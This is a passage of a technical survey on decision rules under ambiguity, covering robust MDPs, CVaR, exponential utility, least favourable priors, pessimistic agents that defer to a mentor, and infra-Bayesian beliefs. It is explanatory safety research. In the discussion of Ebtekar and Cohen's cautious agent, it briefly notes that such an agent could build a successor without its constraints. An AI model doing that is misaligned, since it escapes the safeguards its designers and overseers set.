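whatever p is. An s-rectangular model lets nature set p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B. The agent then refuses the gamble and can guarantee only 0. This case also shows why planning one state at a time fails without rectangularity. An agent that is certain to start in B should never gamble, while one that might have started in A should gamble half the time, so the best action in B depends on a state the agent isn't in.

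*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainty sets with correlated states often arise in practice. For example, a robot may not know how slippery a building's floor is, but the same floor is in every room. A rectangular model assumes that the errors in all states are unfavourable at once, which is very unlikely for a hundred states even if the errors are independent.

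*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* describes one compromise, r-rectangularity. The transition probabilities in every state are weighted combinations of r unknown factors. Nature chooses each factor separately, and each choice affects every state that uses that factor. The worst case can still be calculated efficiently, but the designer has to know the weights in advance.

Rectangular models can also understate the value of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The agent doesn't know which action is which, but it can pick one at random, then repeat it if the reward was 1 and switch if it was 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected total of about 4.29. The best policy that ignores the past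 guarantees about 2.37, which is the value the robust Bellman equation gives.

The difference depends on when nature can randomize. If nature tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide which action is good, the agent can still learn which one it is, and its guarantee remains 4.29. If K also contains every average of the two transition functions, nature can in effect toss a new coin at each visit. Past results then give no information about the next one, and the best possible guarantee is 2.37. An agent that holds an ensemble of complete models and takes a new minimum at every step makes a similar mistake, because it plans as if the true model could change from one step to the next.

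### Beliefs as scores of inconsistency

All of these models divide probability distributions into those that the agent considers possible and those it doesn't. In July 2026, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple proposed a more general representation, in which a belief is a function B that gives every probability distribution P a score B(P) for how inconsistent P is with what the agent believes. A score of 0 means that P is fully consistent with the belief, and an infinite score excludes P. The function must be lower semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of distributions with scores of at most c converges, the limit also has a score of at most c.

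An agent with several beliefs adds the scores they give each distribution. A credal set, for example, corresponds to a function that is 0 for distributions in the set and infinite for all others. The sum of two such functions is 0 for distributions in both sets and infinite elsewhere, so it represents the intersection of the sets.

Bayesian updating also becomes addition. For a prior Q, the score of P is KL(P ‖ Q). An observation D gives a score of 0 to distributions under which D is certain, and an infinite score to the rest. For every P that remains, the sum is

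KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ Q given D) + ln(1/Q(D)).

The distribution with the lowest score is the usual Bayesian posterior, Q given D. The last term is the same for every remaining P, and measures how surprising the observation was. Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses, which gave the observation probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 2/3. The same posterior minimises the sum of scores, but the minimum is ln(1/0.015), or about 4.2, instead of 0. Ordinary updating discards this number, which the agent might have used to notice that neither hypothesis fits well. The number is hard to interpret on its own, though, because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable even under a good hypothesis.

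Scores can also represent beliefs that no credal set can. Suppose the agent knows that a coin's probability of heads differs from one half by at least 0.05, but not in which direction. A credal set has to be convex, so if it contains 0.4 and 0.6 it must also contain 0.5. The added probabilities don't affect the worst case of any one policy, but they matter when the agent learns more. If it then finds out that the difference is at most 0.05, adding the scores leaves only 0.45 and 0.55, while the credal set still allows everything between them.

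Dalrymple shows that the proposal contains Bayesian priors, conditional distributions, credal sets and coherent upper previsions, which assign a highest expected value to every bet. It also contains the sets that Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli use for programs with both random and adversarial choices, and one class of infra-Bayesian beliefs, part of which is equivalent to the beliefs in a weighted version of minimax regret. Each translation preserves the order of beliefs by strength. An agent with a belief of this kind still needs a decision rule to get from scores to actions, such as maximin over the distributions that score 0.

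The proposal also covers probabilistic dependency graphs, which Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern developed. In these graphs, the modeller states local probabilities, such as the chance of rain given clouds, and a degree of confidence in each. The probabilities may contradict one another. The graph defines a function that scores how badly each overall distribution conflicts with what the modeller stated. Dalrymple took the idea of scoring inconsistency from Richardson's work.

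Richardson welcomed the proposal but objected that such functions are very hard to specify. People already complain that maintaining one probability distribution over every variable of interest is too difficult. A distribution over just twenty yes-or-no variables consists of more than a million numbers. A belief in Dalrymple's sense has to score every possible distribution of that size, and the modeller has far more choices to make with less guidance. A dependency graph reduces the work to a limited number of local judgements.

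Dalrymple answered that the functions give beliefs a common meaning, and that people need not write them by hand. A modeller could use a dependency graph or some other convenient language, and software would translate it into a function. Dalrymple considers dependency graphs the best such language so far. Richardson found this largely persuasive but worried about what the translation loses. A modeller might state the probability of X and the probability of Y given X, or instead the probability of Y and the probability of X given Y. If the modeller is equally confident in each statement, both descriptions can produce the same function. If the modeller later discovers that the estimate of Y given X came from a faulty instrument, the graph shows which statement to withdraw, but the function doesn't.

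## Representing the worst case with a single probability distribution

A single probability distribution is much easier to specify than a score for every possible distribution, and machine learning engineers already know how to learn one from data. An ordinary Bayesian model can also supply quite a lot of caution, so a designer may want to check how much before replacing it with something larger. Sometimes the designer changes only how the agent uses its probabilities, and sometimes a plain expected-utility maximiser is cautious because of its prior.

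### The worst of the most probable hypotheses

A Bayesian agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses after taking account of its observations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the posterior to decide which hypotheses count for the worst case. Their agent takes hypotheses in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then follows the rule:

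choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, ν) over all hypotheses ν in that group,

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of following π from now on if ν is true.

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. Policy A has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and policy B has 0.6 under all three. With β = 0.95, the agent needs only the first two hypotheses, whose probabilities sum to 0.97, and it picks A because A's minimum expected reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. With β = 0.98, the agent has to include the third hypothesis, so A's minimum falls to 0 and the agent picks B.

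A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It hands control to the mentor if that figure exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

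The safety guarantee covers any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can recognise E within the computing limits that define the agent's hypotheses. With at least the following probability, the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter consider a hypothesis that matches the true environment exactly until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The number c is the prior probability of this hypothesis divided by w. Until E happens, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio between them. If β is high enough to keep the doomsday hypothesis in the group, any policy that causes E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore picks something else or calls the mentor. The designers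 never have to describe E, or even think of it.

The guarantee requires a very high β. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. A long period of supervised operation helps, because it raises the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, 1 − β can be fifty times larger. But an agent this pessimistic may still defer to its mentor for so long that it is of little use, and Cohen and Hutter have no tractable algorithm for it except with very simple hypotheses.

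All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. Taking a minimum over hypotheses protects the agent from believing a wrong hypothesis too soon, but it doesn't help if the true one is missing.

### The average of the worst outcomes

A designer can keep one distribution and measure how bad its worst outcomes are, instead of looking for the worst hypothesis. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banking regulators use, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the expected value when α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome that has any probability as α approaches 0.

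CVaR is also a lower expectation. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the standard formula, which for a policy with utility U under a model P is

CVaR_α(U) = min of E_Q[U] over all Q with Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every outcome x.

Nature makes the average as low as possible by multiplying the probability of the worst outcomes by 1/α, the most the cap allows, until no probability is left for the rest. This selects exactly the worst fraction α. The cap has the same form as a quantiliser's, except that it limits how far nature can depart from the model instead of how far the agent can depart from a trusted base.

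The choice of α determines which errors in the model the guarantee covers. With α = 0.2, the guarantee holds if no outcome is more than five times as likely as the model predicts. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) accordingly interprets CVaR as a worst-case expectation under a perturbed model. But the rule doesn't protect against a disaster to which the model assigns zero probability, because five times zero is still zero.

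CVaR can also make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent will toss a fair coin. Tails pays 20. After heads, the agent can take 4 for certain or an even chance of 3 or 13. Before the toss, the worst half of its outcomes is the whole heads branch, which averages 4 with the sure payment and 8 with the gamble, so it plans to gamble. After the coin lands heads, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is the 3, so an agent that applies the same rule again takes the 4.

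One remedy is for the agent to track how much nature has already changed the probabilities. If α = 0.2 and nature has doubled the probability of the first step, it can multiply the probability of what follows only by another 2.5, so the agent should continue with α = 0.4. Researchers built planning algorithms on this idea from 2015 until 2023, when others found cases in which the algorithms return the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain that the planner can assume adjustments at different points that don't fit together into one worst case for the whole history. The calculated value is then higher than the policy's true CVaR, so the policy looks safer than it is. They also construct a problem where no single policy that tracks α this way is optimal for every initial α, and advise developers to train a separate policy for each level of caution they need.

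### Exponential utility and the price of pessimism

A cap treats every distribution inside the limit alike and excludes everything outside it. A gentler method lets nature choose any distribution Q but charges for the distance between Q and the model. If the charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result has a simple form:

min over Q of { E_Q[U] + (1/k) · KL(Q ‖ P) } = −(1/k) · ln E_P[e^(−kU)].

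A larger k makes the value more pessimistic. As k shrinks toward zero, the penalty for departing from P grows, and the value approaches the ordinary average under P. As k grows without limit, the value approaches that of the worst outcome with nonzero probability under P.

*Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses this identity to connect robust control with risk aversion. To see why it holds, let Q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each P(x) by e^(−kU(x)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For any Q, the quantity in braces equals the right-hand side plus (1/k) · KL(Q ‖ Q*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the quantity is smallest at Q*, where it equals the right-hand side.

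The table applies both rules to a policy with three possible outcomes, using α = 0.2 and k = 0.2.

| | Model | Worst case for CVaR | Worst case with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of utility 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Probability of utility 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Probability of utility 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Expected utility | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.68 |
| Penalty | none | none | 1.48 |
| Value of the policy | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.16 |

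If the alternative is a certain utility of 5, an agent that uses CVaR takes it, while the penalised agent keeps the risky policy. With k = 0.5, the risky policy's penalised value falls to about 4.10, so the penalised agent takes the alternative too.

The right-hand side of the identity contains no adversary and ranks policies in the same order as the expected value of −e^(−kU). An ordinary Bayesian with that utility function therefore makes the same choices as an agent that imagines nature working against it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) notes that the game against nature can be hard to solve directly, whereas the right-hand side needs only an average. For small k, the value is roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance, which gives 6.38 in the example.

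Economists call the penalised rule multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced for a decision maker who doubts a model. A closely related rule sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of penalising it. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that the two can be studied in the same way, with the penalty weight acting as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. In the table, the penalised worst case has a divergence of about 0.30 from the model. It is also the worst distribution within that divergence, so a hard limit of 0.30 would give the policy a value of 4.68.

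Both are convex risk measures, a broad class of cautious ways to value uncertain outcomes. According to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025), every convex risk measure is a worst-case expectation with some penalty on departures from a reference distribution. Credal sets also fit this form, with the same zero-or-infinite penalty they had when written as Dalrymple's scores.

Exponential utility is sensitive to units, so a designer can't choose k without knowing what a unit of utility is worth. Doubling every utility in the table doubles the CVaR, from 2.5 to 5, but raises the penalised value only from 6.16 to 9.43. For this reason, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes exponential utility from the "coherent" risk measures, a class that includes CVaR.

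In return, the agent keeps to its plans more easily. In the coin example, tails contributes the same amount to the average of e^(−kU) whatever the agent does after heads, so learning that the coin landed heads doesn't reverse the choice. With discounting, the agent has to multiply k by the discount factor every period to follow its original plan. If the factor is 0.9, k falls to about 35% of its starting value after ten periods. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps k fixed and reapplies the formula to the future value at each step. This gives a simple Bellman equation, but for a slightly different objective.

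Learning the worst case from samples is harder. Any distribution other than Q* makes the quantity in braces too high. Jonnalagadda and colleagues train an auxiliary distribution to match the transitions the agent observes, so, as they point out, it converges on P rather than Q*. In the table, using P instead of Q* would raise 6.16 back to 7.5. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error, which is zero only if the environment is deterministic.

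A more basic limitation of CVaR and exponential utility is that they depend only on the probability the model assigns to each outcome. If the model gives a well-tested coin and an untested coin the same chance of heads, they rank bets on the two coins equally. They also can't reproduce the common choices in Ellsberg's experiments. They rank one of two bets with the same prize higher only if it is more likely to win, and no single distribution makes all the commonly chosen bets more likely to win than their alternatives.

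A designer can recover the distinction by applying the formulas to hypotheses instead of outcomes. With the three hypotheses from the earlier example and α = 0.05, a CVaR agent averages A's expected reward over the 5% of the posterior where A does worst. This gives (0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.8)/0.05 = 0.32, so the agent picks B. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.95 picked A because it drops the least probable hypotheses before looking for the worst one, whereas CVaR can give those hypotheses most of the weight.

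### The least favourable prior

The rules so far add pessimism to a given set of probabilities. A Bayesian could also put the pessimism into the prior and then maximise the ordinary average. Let B be a prior over possible environments, and let U(π, B) be the average utility of π under it. The minimax theorem says that, under certain conditions,

max over π of min over B of U(π, B) = min over B of max over π of U(π, B).

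The left-hand side is the highest utility that any policy can guarantee. The right-hand side is the maximum expected utility a Bayesian can achieve under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes this maximum as low as possible. When the two sides are equal, the maximin policy is one of the policies that maximise expected utility under that prior.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equality for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, when the reward function is known, the time limit is fixed and the agent can randomise. They leave open whether it holds for some common infinite families of priors, and they conjecture that it generally fails if the agent can't randomise.

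In the slot machine example, R pays 1 with probability p, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and T does well when R does badly. The least favourable prior assigns probability 9/14 to p = 0.4 and 5/14 to p = 0.9. Under this prior, R and T both have an expected reward of about 0.579, the same as the maximin mixture of the two guarantees.

But a Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between R, T and every mixture of them. Only one mixture guarantees 0.579, and R or T alone guarantees much less. If a rounding error raises the probability of p = 0.4 from 0.643 to 0.65, the Bayesian strictly prefers T, the option with the worst guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn more generally that the best response to the worst prior need not be the maximin policy. The designer therefore has to compute the policy as well as the prior.

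The least favourable prior depends on which options are available, so it isn't a belief about the world in the usual sense either. Without T, it puts all its weight on p = 0.4. Adding T moves more than a third of that weight to p = 0.9, although the agent has learned nothing about R. A designer who stored this prior and reused it for a different task would have no guarantee.

In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace utility with regret, because the worst case for utility could be a world where every reward is zero and no policy matters. Their worst-case prior maximises how far the agent falls short, on average, of one that knows the true environment. For two slot machines with a discount factor of 0.9, this prior gives both machines the same distribution of payout rates, with slightly more weight on very high and very low rates than a uniform prior has. The agent therefore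 starts with no reason to prefer either machine, but could lose a lot by picking the wrong one.

They also tested policies on sets of 16 randomly generated environments, with five steps in each. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior, which can leave the agent poorly prepared for particular environments even though it weights them all equally. In a harder test with infinitely many environments and 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the minimax policy, but the approximation was still the most robust of the three policies they compared under six priors.

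### Universal priors and worst-case cost

The universal distribution m comes close to being a least favourable prior for every problem at once. It gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, so simple strings are more probable than random-looking ones. It is usually used to formalise the preference for simple explanations, so a link with worst cases is unexpected.

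Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove the link for the running time of algorithms. Let T(n) be the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of length n. If the algorithm always finishes, there is a constant c, the same for every n, such that

T(n)/c ≤ average time under m on inputs of length n ≤ T(n).

The second inequality is obvious, since an average can't exceed the maximum. The proof of the first uses the fact that m is never much smaller than any other distribution P that a program can approximate from below: c · m(x) ≥ P(x) for every x. It constructs a P that moves all the weight m gives to inputs of length n onto the slowest one. Then m must give that input at least 1/c of the weight, so this input alone contributes at least T(n)/c to the average.

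For example, quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes time proportional to n log n on average for a randomly ordered list of n items, but it can take time proportional to n² if the list is already sorted or nearly so. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so m makes them probable, and the average time under m also grows like n².

The constant matters more for an agent choosing between policies than it does for running times. It is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits needed to describe P, so a 20-bit description gives a factor of about a million. That factor doesn't affect whether a running time grows like n² or n log n. But if the prior divides the weight of a possible loss of 100 by a million, an agent comparing that loss with a gain of 1 will almost ignore it.

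The solution in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, is to make the imagined loss large enough to overcome the constant. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward under a universal prior. The true rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. If p is the probability that the reward will be −L from now on, the agent's value, scaled as an average reward per step, is at most

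1 · (1 − p) − L · p = 1 − (L + 1) · p.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its value falls to −1 or below, so a probability p = 2/(L + 1) that the reward will drop to −L for good is always enough to make it do so. With L = 999, p is 0.2%. The universal prior gives some weight to worlds in which everything is normal until an event E and the reward is −L ever after, much like the doomsday hypothesis in Cohen and Hutter's proof. If a short program can recognise E, this weight is not very small. An agent used to rewards near 1 has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose, so it is cautious.

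Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to trigger E if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this doesn't depend on the prior probability of the true environment. The agent also calls a mentor at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does. Over the first T steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3).

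Each extra bit in the description of E doubles both the L that the guarantee requires and the upper limit on how often the agent has to call a mentor for safety. The agent treats beneficial novelties just like harmful ones, so if a short program can recognise an achievement that was beyond its mentors, the agent may never achieve it either. It could also build a successor without the same constraints. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, and the capability result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Still, the design shows that an agent can be very cautious about the unknown without taking a minimum over distributions.

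A universal prior also contains something like a credal set. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the missing probability as ignorance. It could belong to any continuation, and a pessimistic agent assigns it to the worst one. The paper concedes that this interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent could get its large imagined loss from such pessimism, by counting missing rewards as −L.

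### A coin that is unfair in an unknown direction

Dalrymple, who proposed scoring distributions for inconsistency, gives an example meant to show that no single distribution can represent the worst case. A coin is more than 5% unfair, but the agent doesn't know in which direction or by how much. The agent can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has a probability of 45%, and all three bets have the same prize.

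As with the election bets and the 45% lottery ticket, no single probability of heads makes the die the best option, so an expected-utility maximiser never picks it. Adding more variables to the distribution doesn't help, because any joint distribution still implies some overall probability of heads. But the die seems a sensible choice if a very reliable predictor foresaw the agent's bet and chose a coin that would make that bet lose. An agent whose credal set includes every probability of heads from 0 to 1 does choose the die.

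The predictor matters to this example, because if the coin doesn't respond to the agent, a maximin agent also rejects the die. It can guarantee a one-half chance by picking a side of the coin at random, as it could with the urn of unknown colours. The die is its best choice only if it can't randomise or if the predictor can foresee the result of the randomisation.

Several commenters replied that a Bayesian can deal with the predictor by using probabilities conditional on the agent's own bet. One proposed a hypothesis in which the coin always lands opposite to the bet. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a probability a, and otherwise considers heads and tails equally likely. Then

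P(win | bet on heads) = P(win | bet on tails) = (1 − a)/2,

which is below 0.45 whenever a is above 0.1. So an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance of such a trick should choose the die, and it needs no worst-case rule to do so. Another commenter added that a model has to predict the consequences of actions anyway, since otherwise the agent wouldn't know that driving into a building is a bad idea.

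Dalrymple answered that a conditional distribution is a family of probability distributions, one for each bet, and not itself a probability distribution. An agent that relies on it has already given up on describing the coin with a single distribution. He accepts such families as legitimate beliefs and includes them in his own framework, but he regards a coin "chosen adversarially" as demonic choice, which no probability can express.

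The two sides agree that the die can be the right bet, and differ mainly over what counts as a single distribution. As in Newcomb's problem, a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, so Dalrymple is right that a distribution over the coin's result alone is not enough. But a world model, as defined here, already predicts what follows from each policy, so any Bayesian whose model has that form can use the commenters' solution.

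Their solution still needs a value for a. Putting a prior over a leaves the same problem, because only the prior's average affects the choice, and two designers with the same evidence could put that average on opposite sides of 10%. If the agent knows only that a is between 0 and 0.3, each coin bet has a lower expectation of 0.35, and an agent using maximin picks the die without having to choose a value for a.

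## The infra-Bayesian decision rule

Taking a minimum over hypotheses doesn't protect an agent whose hypotheses are all false, and in the real world they nearly always are. The world includes the agent itself, along with people and other machines, so the agent can't hold a complete and accurate description of it. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this failure of realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment undescribed, so it can be true even if the agent could never describe that part.

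### An agent smaller than its world

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent can't have a perfect model even of itself. If the agent learns a prediction of what it will do, it may do the opposite. The agent also has to work with many hypotheses, so it needs more computation than any one of them and is too complex for any of them to describe fully.

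Two equally powerful agents have the same difficulty with each other. Kosoy's post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents* describes an extreme case involving AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment. AIXI itself isn't computable, so it doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI. Limiting the complexity of the environments doesn't help, because the agent is always more complex than the limit.

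For any Bayesian predictor, there is a sequence of bits that it predicts no better than chance. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the predictor never gives the bit that occurs a probability above one half. The sequence follows a definite rule, but applying the rule requires running the predictor, so the predictor can't include the sequence among its hypotheses.

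A Bayesian can also fail without an opponent. Suppose that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to model and are 1 about half the time. The Bayesian has two hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.99. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Four consecutive bits with one 1 and one 0 in the odd places have a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 under the first hypothesis and 1/16 = 0.0625 under the second. The odds therefore shift toward the second hypothesis by a factor of about 6.3 for every four bits, and the Bayesian soon becomes almost certain that the even bits are random. It rejects a true rule about the even bits because the only hypothesis that included the rule also assigned the wrong probability to the odd bits.

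The designer could fix this case by adding a third hypothesis, in which even bits are 0 and odd bits are coin tosses. But *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that a learner can give weight to every computable source and still fail to learn a computable rule that holds only at certain positions in a sequence.

Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low complexity. All of their hypotheses have low complexity, and the probabilities of those hypotheses add up to one. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that the world has some properties simple enough to learn. For example, it can hypothesize that all even-numbered bits are 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits open, even if no program could compute them.

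### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy first called such hypotheses incomplete models. For example, an agent may know that two bits differ but not which one is 1. Its credal set then contains every distribution that divides the probability between 01 and 10. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents* proposed putting an ordinary prior over incomplete models and choosing a policy by minimax regret.

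Kosoy preferred minimax regret at that stage because of how the two rules handle slot machines whose payout rates are completely unknown. No policy can guarantee more than the minimum payoff, even after a machine has paid well for a long time, so maximin doesn't tell the agent what to do. Minimax regret does, because an agent that ignores a good machine earns far less than it could have.

Kosoy later went back to maximin, mainly because the mathematics was simpler, and began with forecasting alone, where the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. The proof in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses hypothetical gamblers who place bets that are sure to be profitable if a particular incomplete model is true. The forecaster has to choose predictions that stop the gamblers from winning indefinitely, so its forecasts eventually agree with every true model on its list.

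In 2020 Appel planned to write a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the mathematics didn't work. For example, there seemed to be no good way to update a set of environments after an observation. Appel and Kosoy worked together for about five months and developed a more general theory, which they published as a sequence of posts and named infra-Bayesianism. Much of it comes from the older field of imprecise probability, which already had credal sets and lower expectations. Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was connecting these ideas to reinforcement learning.

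Later work has made the theory more concrete. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied slot machines that each have a fixed but unknown credal set, from which an adversary picks a distribution on every round. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

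A competing approach tries to restore realizability with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. Two agents that share an oracle can each include the other among their hypotheses. Kosoy objected that there are many oracles and the agents must all use the same one, which amounts to coordinating them in advance. The oracles are also uncomputable.

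But *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* shows that this approach can handle partial rules too. A single predictor with access to an oracle converges on an incomplete model if the model consists of computable upper and lower bounds on probabilities. In principle, then, an agent can learn a partial rule while still using a single distribution. However, the result concerns only prediction, not how an agent should act on the parts of the world that the rule doesn't cover.

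### Affine measures and infradistributions

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set C_h(π) to every policy π. The set contains all distributions over histories that h allows if the agent follows π. The value of π under h, L_h(π), is its lower expectation over that set.

A list of possible environments would contain redundant information. Suppose that one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome equals the agent's action, 0 or 1, would not affect any decision, because whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves just like one of the first two. Decisions depend only on the set of distributions that each policy could lead to.

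Credal sets already provide everything described so far, including the worst-case evaluation and the ability to leave part of the world open. For an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and never reconsiders it, they would be enough. Appel and Kosoy needed a more general object for updating. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant offset, neither of them negative. It gives a utility function U the value

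a(U) = λ · E_μ[U] + b.

With λ = 1 and b = 0, this is an ordinary expected value. An infradistribution Ψ is a set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

L_Ψ(U) = min of a(U) over all a in Ψ.

Each policy has its own infradistribution, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

In the original version, utilities lie between 0 and 1. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and small changes in utility must lead to small changes in value. The set must also include every affine measure whose addition would never lower the minimum, so that two sets count as the same belief if they give every utility function the same value. It must give the value 0 to a utility function that is 0 everywhere, and 1 to one that is 1 everywhere. This last condition corresponds to the rule in ordinary probability theory that probabilities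 add up to one.

An infradistribution can also be written as a function that assigns a value to every utility function. Under a probability distribution, the value of the average of two utility functions equals the average of their values, while under an infradistribution it is at least that average. Hedging can therefore help an infra-Bayesian agent, as it helps any maximin agent.

The offset mainly records the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, while the scale factor records how probable the observation was. The offset also lets an agent express degrees of caution that a credal set can't. Suppose an agent has 0.5 units of money and can bet any amount x of it on heads, at even odds. If its credal set contains every probability of heads from 0.25 to 0.75, its worst-case expected wealth is 0.5 − 0.5x, so it bets nothing. Kosoy points out that with a credal set and a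 utility that is linear in money, it is always optimal to bet either nothing or as much as possible.

Now add an offset of 0.2 to the distribution with a 0.25 chance of heads. The values at the two ends of the set become

0.5 + 0.5x for the 0.75 chance of heads

0.7 − 0.5x for the 0.25 chance of heads.

The smaller of the two is highest at x = 0.2, where both equal 0.6, so the agent bets 0.2 units.

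The agent never receives the offset as money. If the chance of heads is 0.75, the agent's expected wealth is 0.6, but if the chance is 0.25, its expected wealth is only 0.4. The offset weakens the guarantee by 0.2 in the case where it applies. A credal set guarantees the same minimum for every distribution inside it and nothing for those outside, whereas offsets let the guarantee weaken gradually. Kosoy compares this to a fuzzy set, in which membership is a matter of degree.

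A reader of the 2020 sequence objected that it was unclear which facts about the world should determine the offsets. Someone could choose them to match whatever the agent already wanted to do, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler derived credal sets from an agent's choices. Kosoy's comparison explains what an offset means, but a designer would still have to decide its size.

### Mixtures and unions

An agent can combine its hypotheses in two ways. If it can give them weights, it forms a mixture. For two infradistributions with weights w₁ and w₂, the mixture contains every combination

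w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, with a₁ in Ψ₁ and a₂ in Ψ₂.

The imaginary adversary picks the worst member of each set, but it can't change the weights. Its choice in one set doesn't restrict its choice in the other, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minimums:

L_mixture(π) = w₁ · L₁(π) + w₂ · L₂(π).

If the agent has no basis for weights, it forms the union of the sets. The adversary can then choose the hypothesis as well:

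L_union(π) = the smaller of L₁(π) and L₂(π).

Take the slot machine R again, which pays 1 with an unknown probability p of at most 0.9. Under hypothesis 1, which has weight 0.8, p is at least 0.7. Under hypothesis 2, which has weight 0.2, p is at least 0.4. The mixture gives R a value of

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64,

which is more than the 0.45 that arm S pays for certain. The union gives R a value of only 0.40, so the agent picks S. With the mixture, the agent prefers R whenever hypothesis 1 has a weight above 1/6.

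A Bayesian who was sure that p is exactly 0.7 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2 would also value R at 0.64. The Bayesian and the infra-Bayesian differ once we bring back arm T, whose chance of paying 1 falls from 0.9 to 0 as p rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Beliefs | Value of R | Value of T | Value of S | Best single arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with p exactly 0.7 or 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.45 | R |
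| Mixture of the two hypotheses | 0.64 | 0 | 0.45 | R |
| Union of the two hypotheses | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | S |

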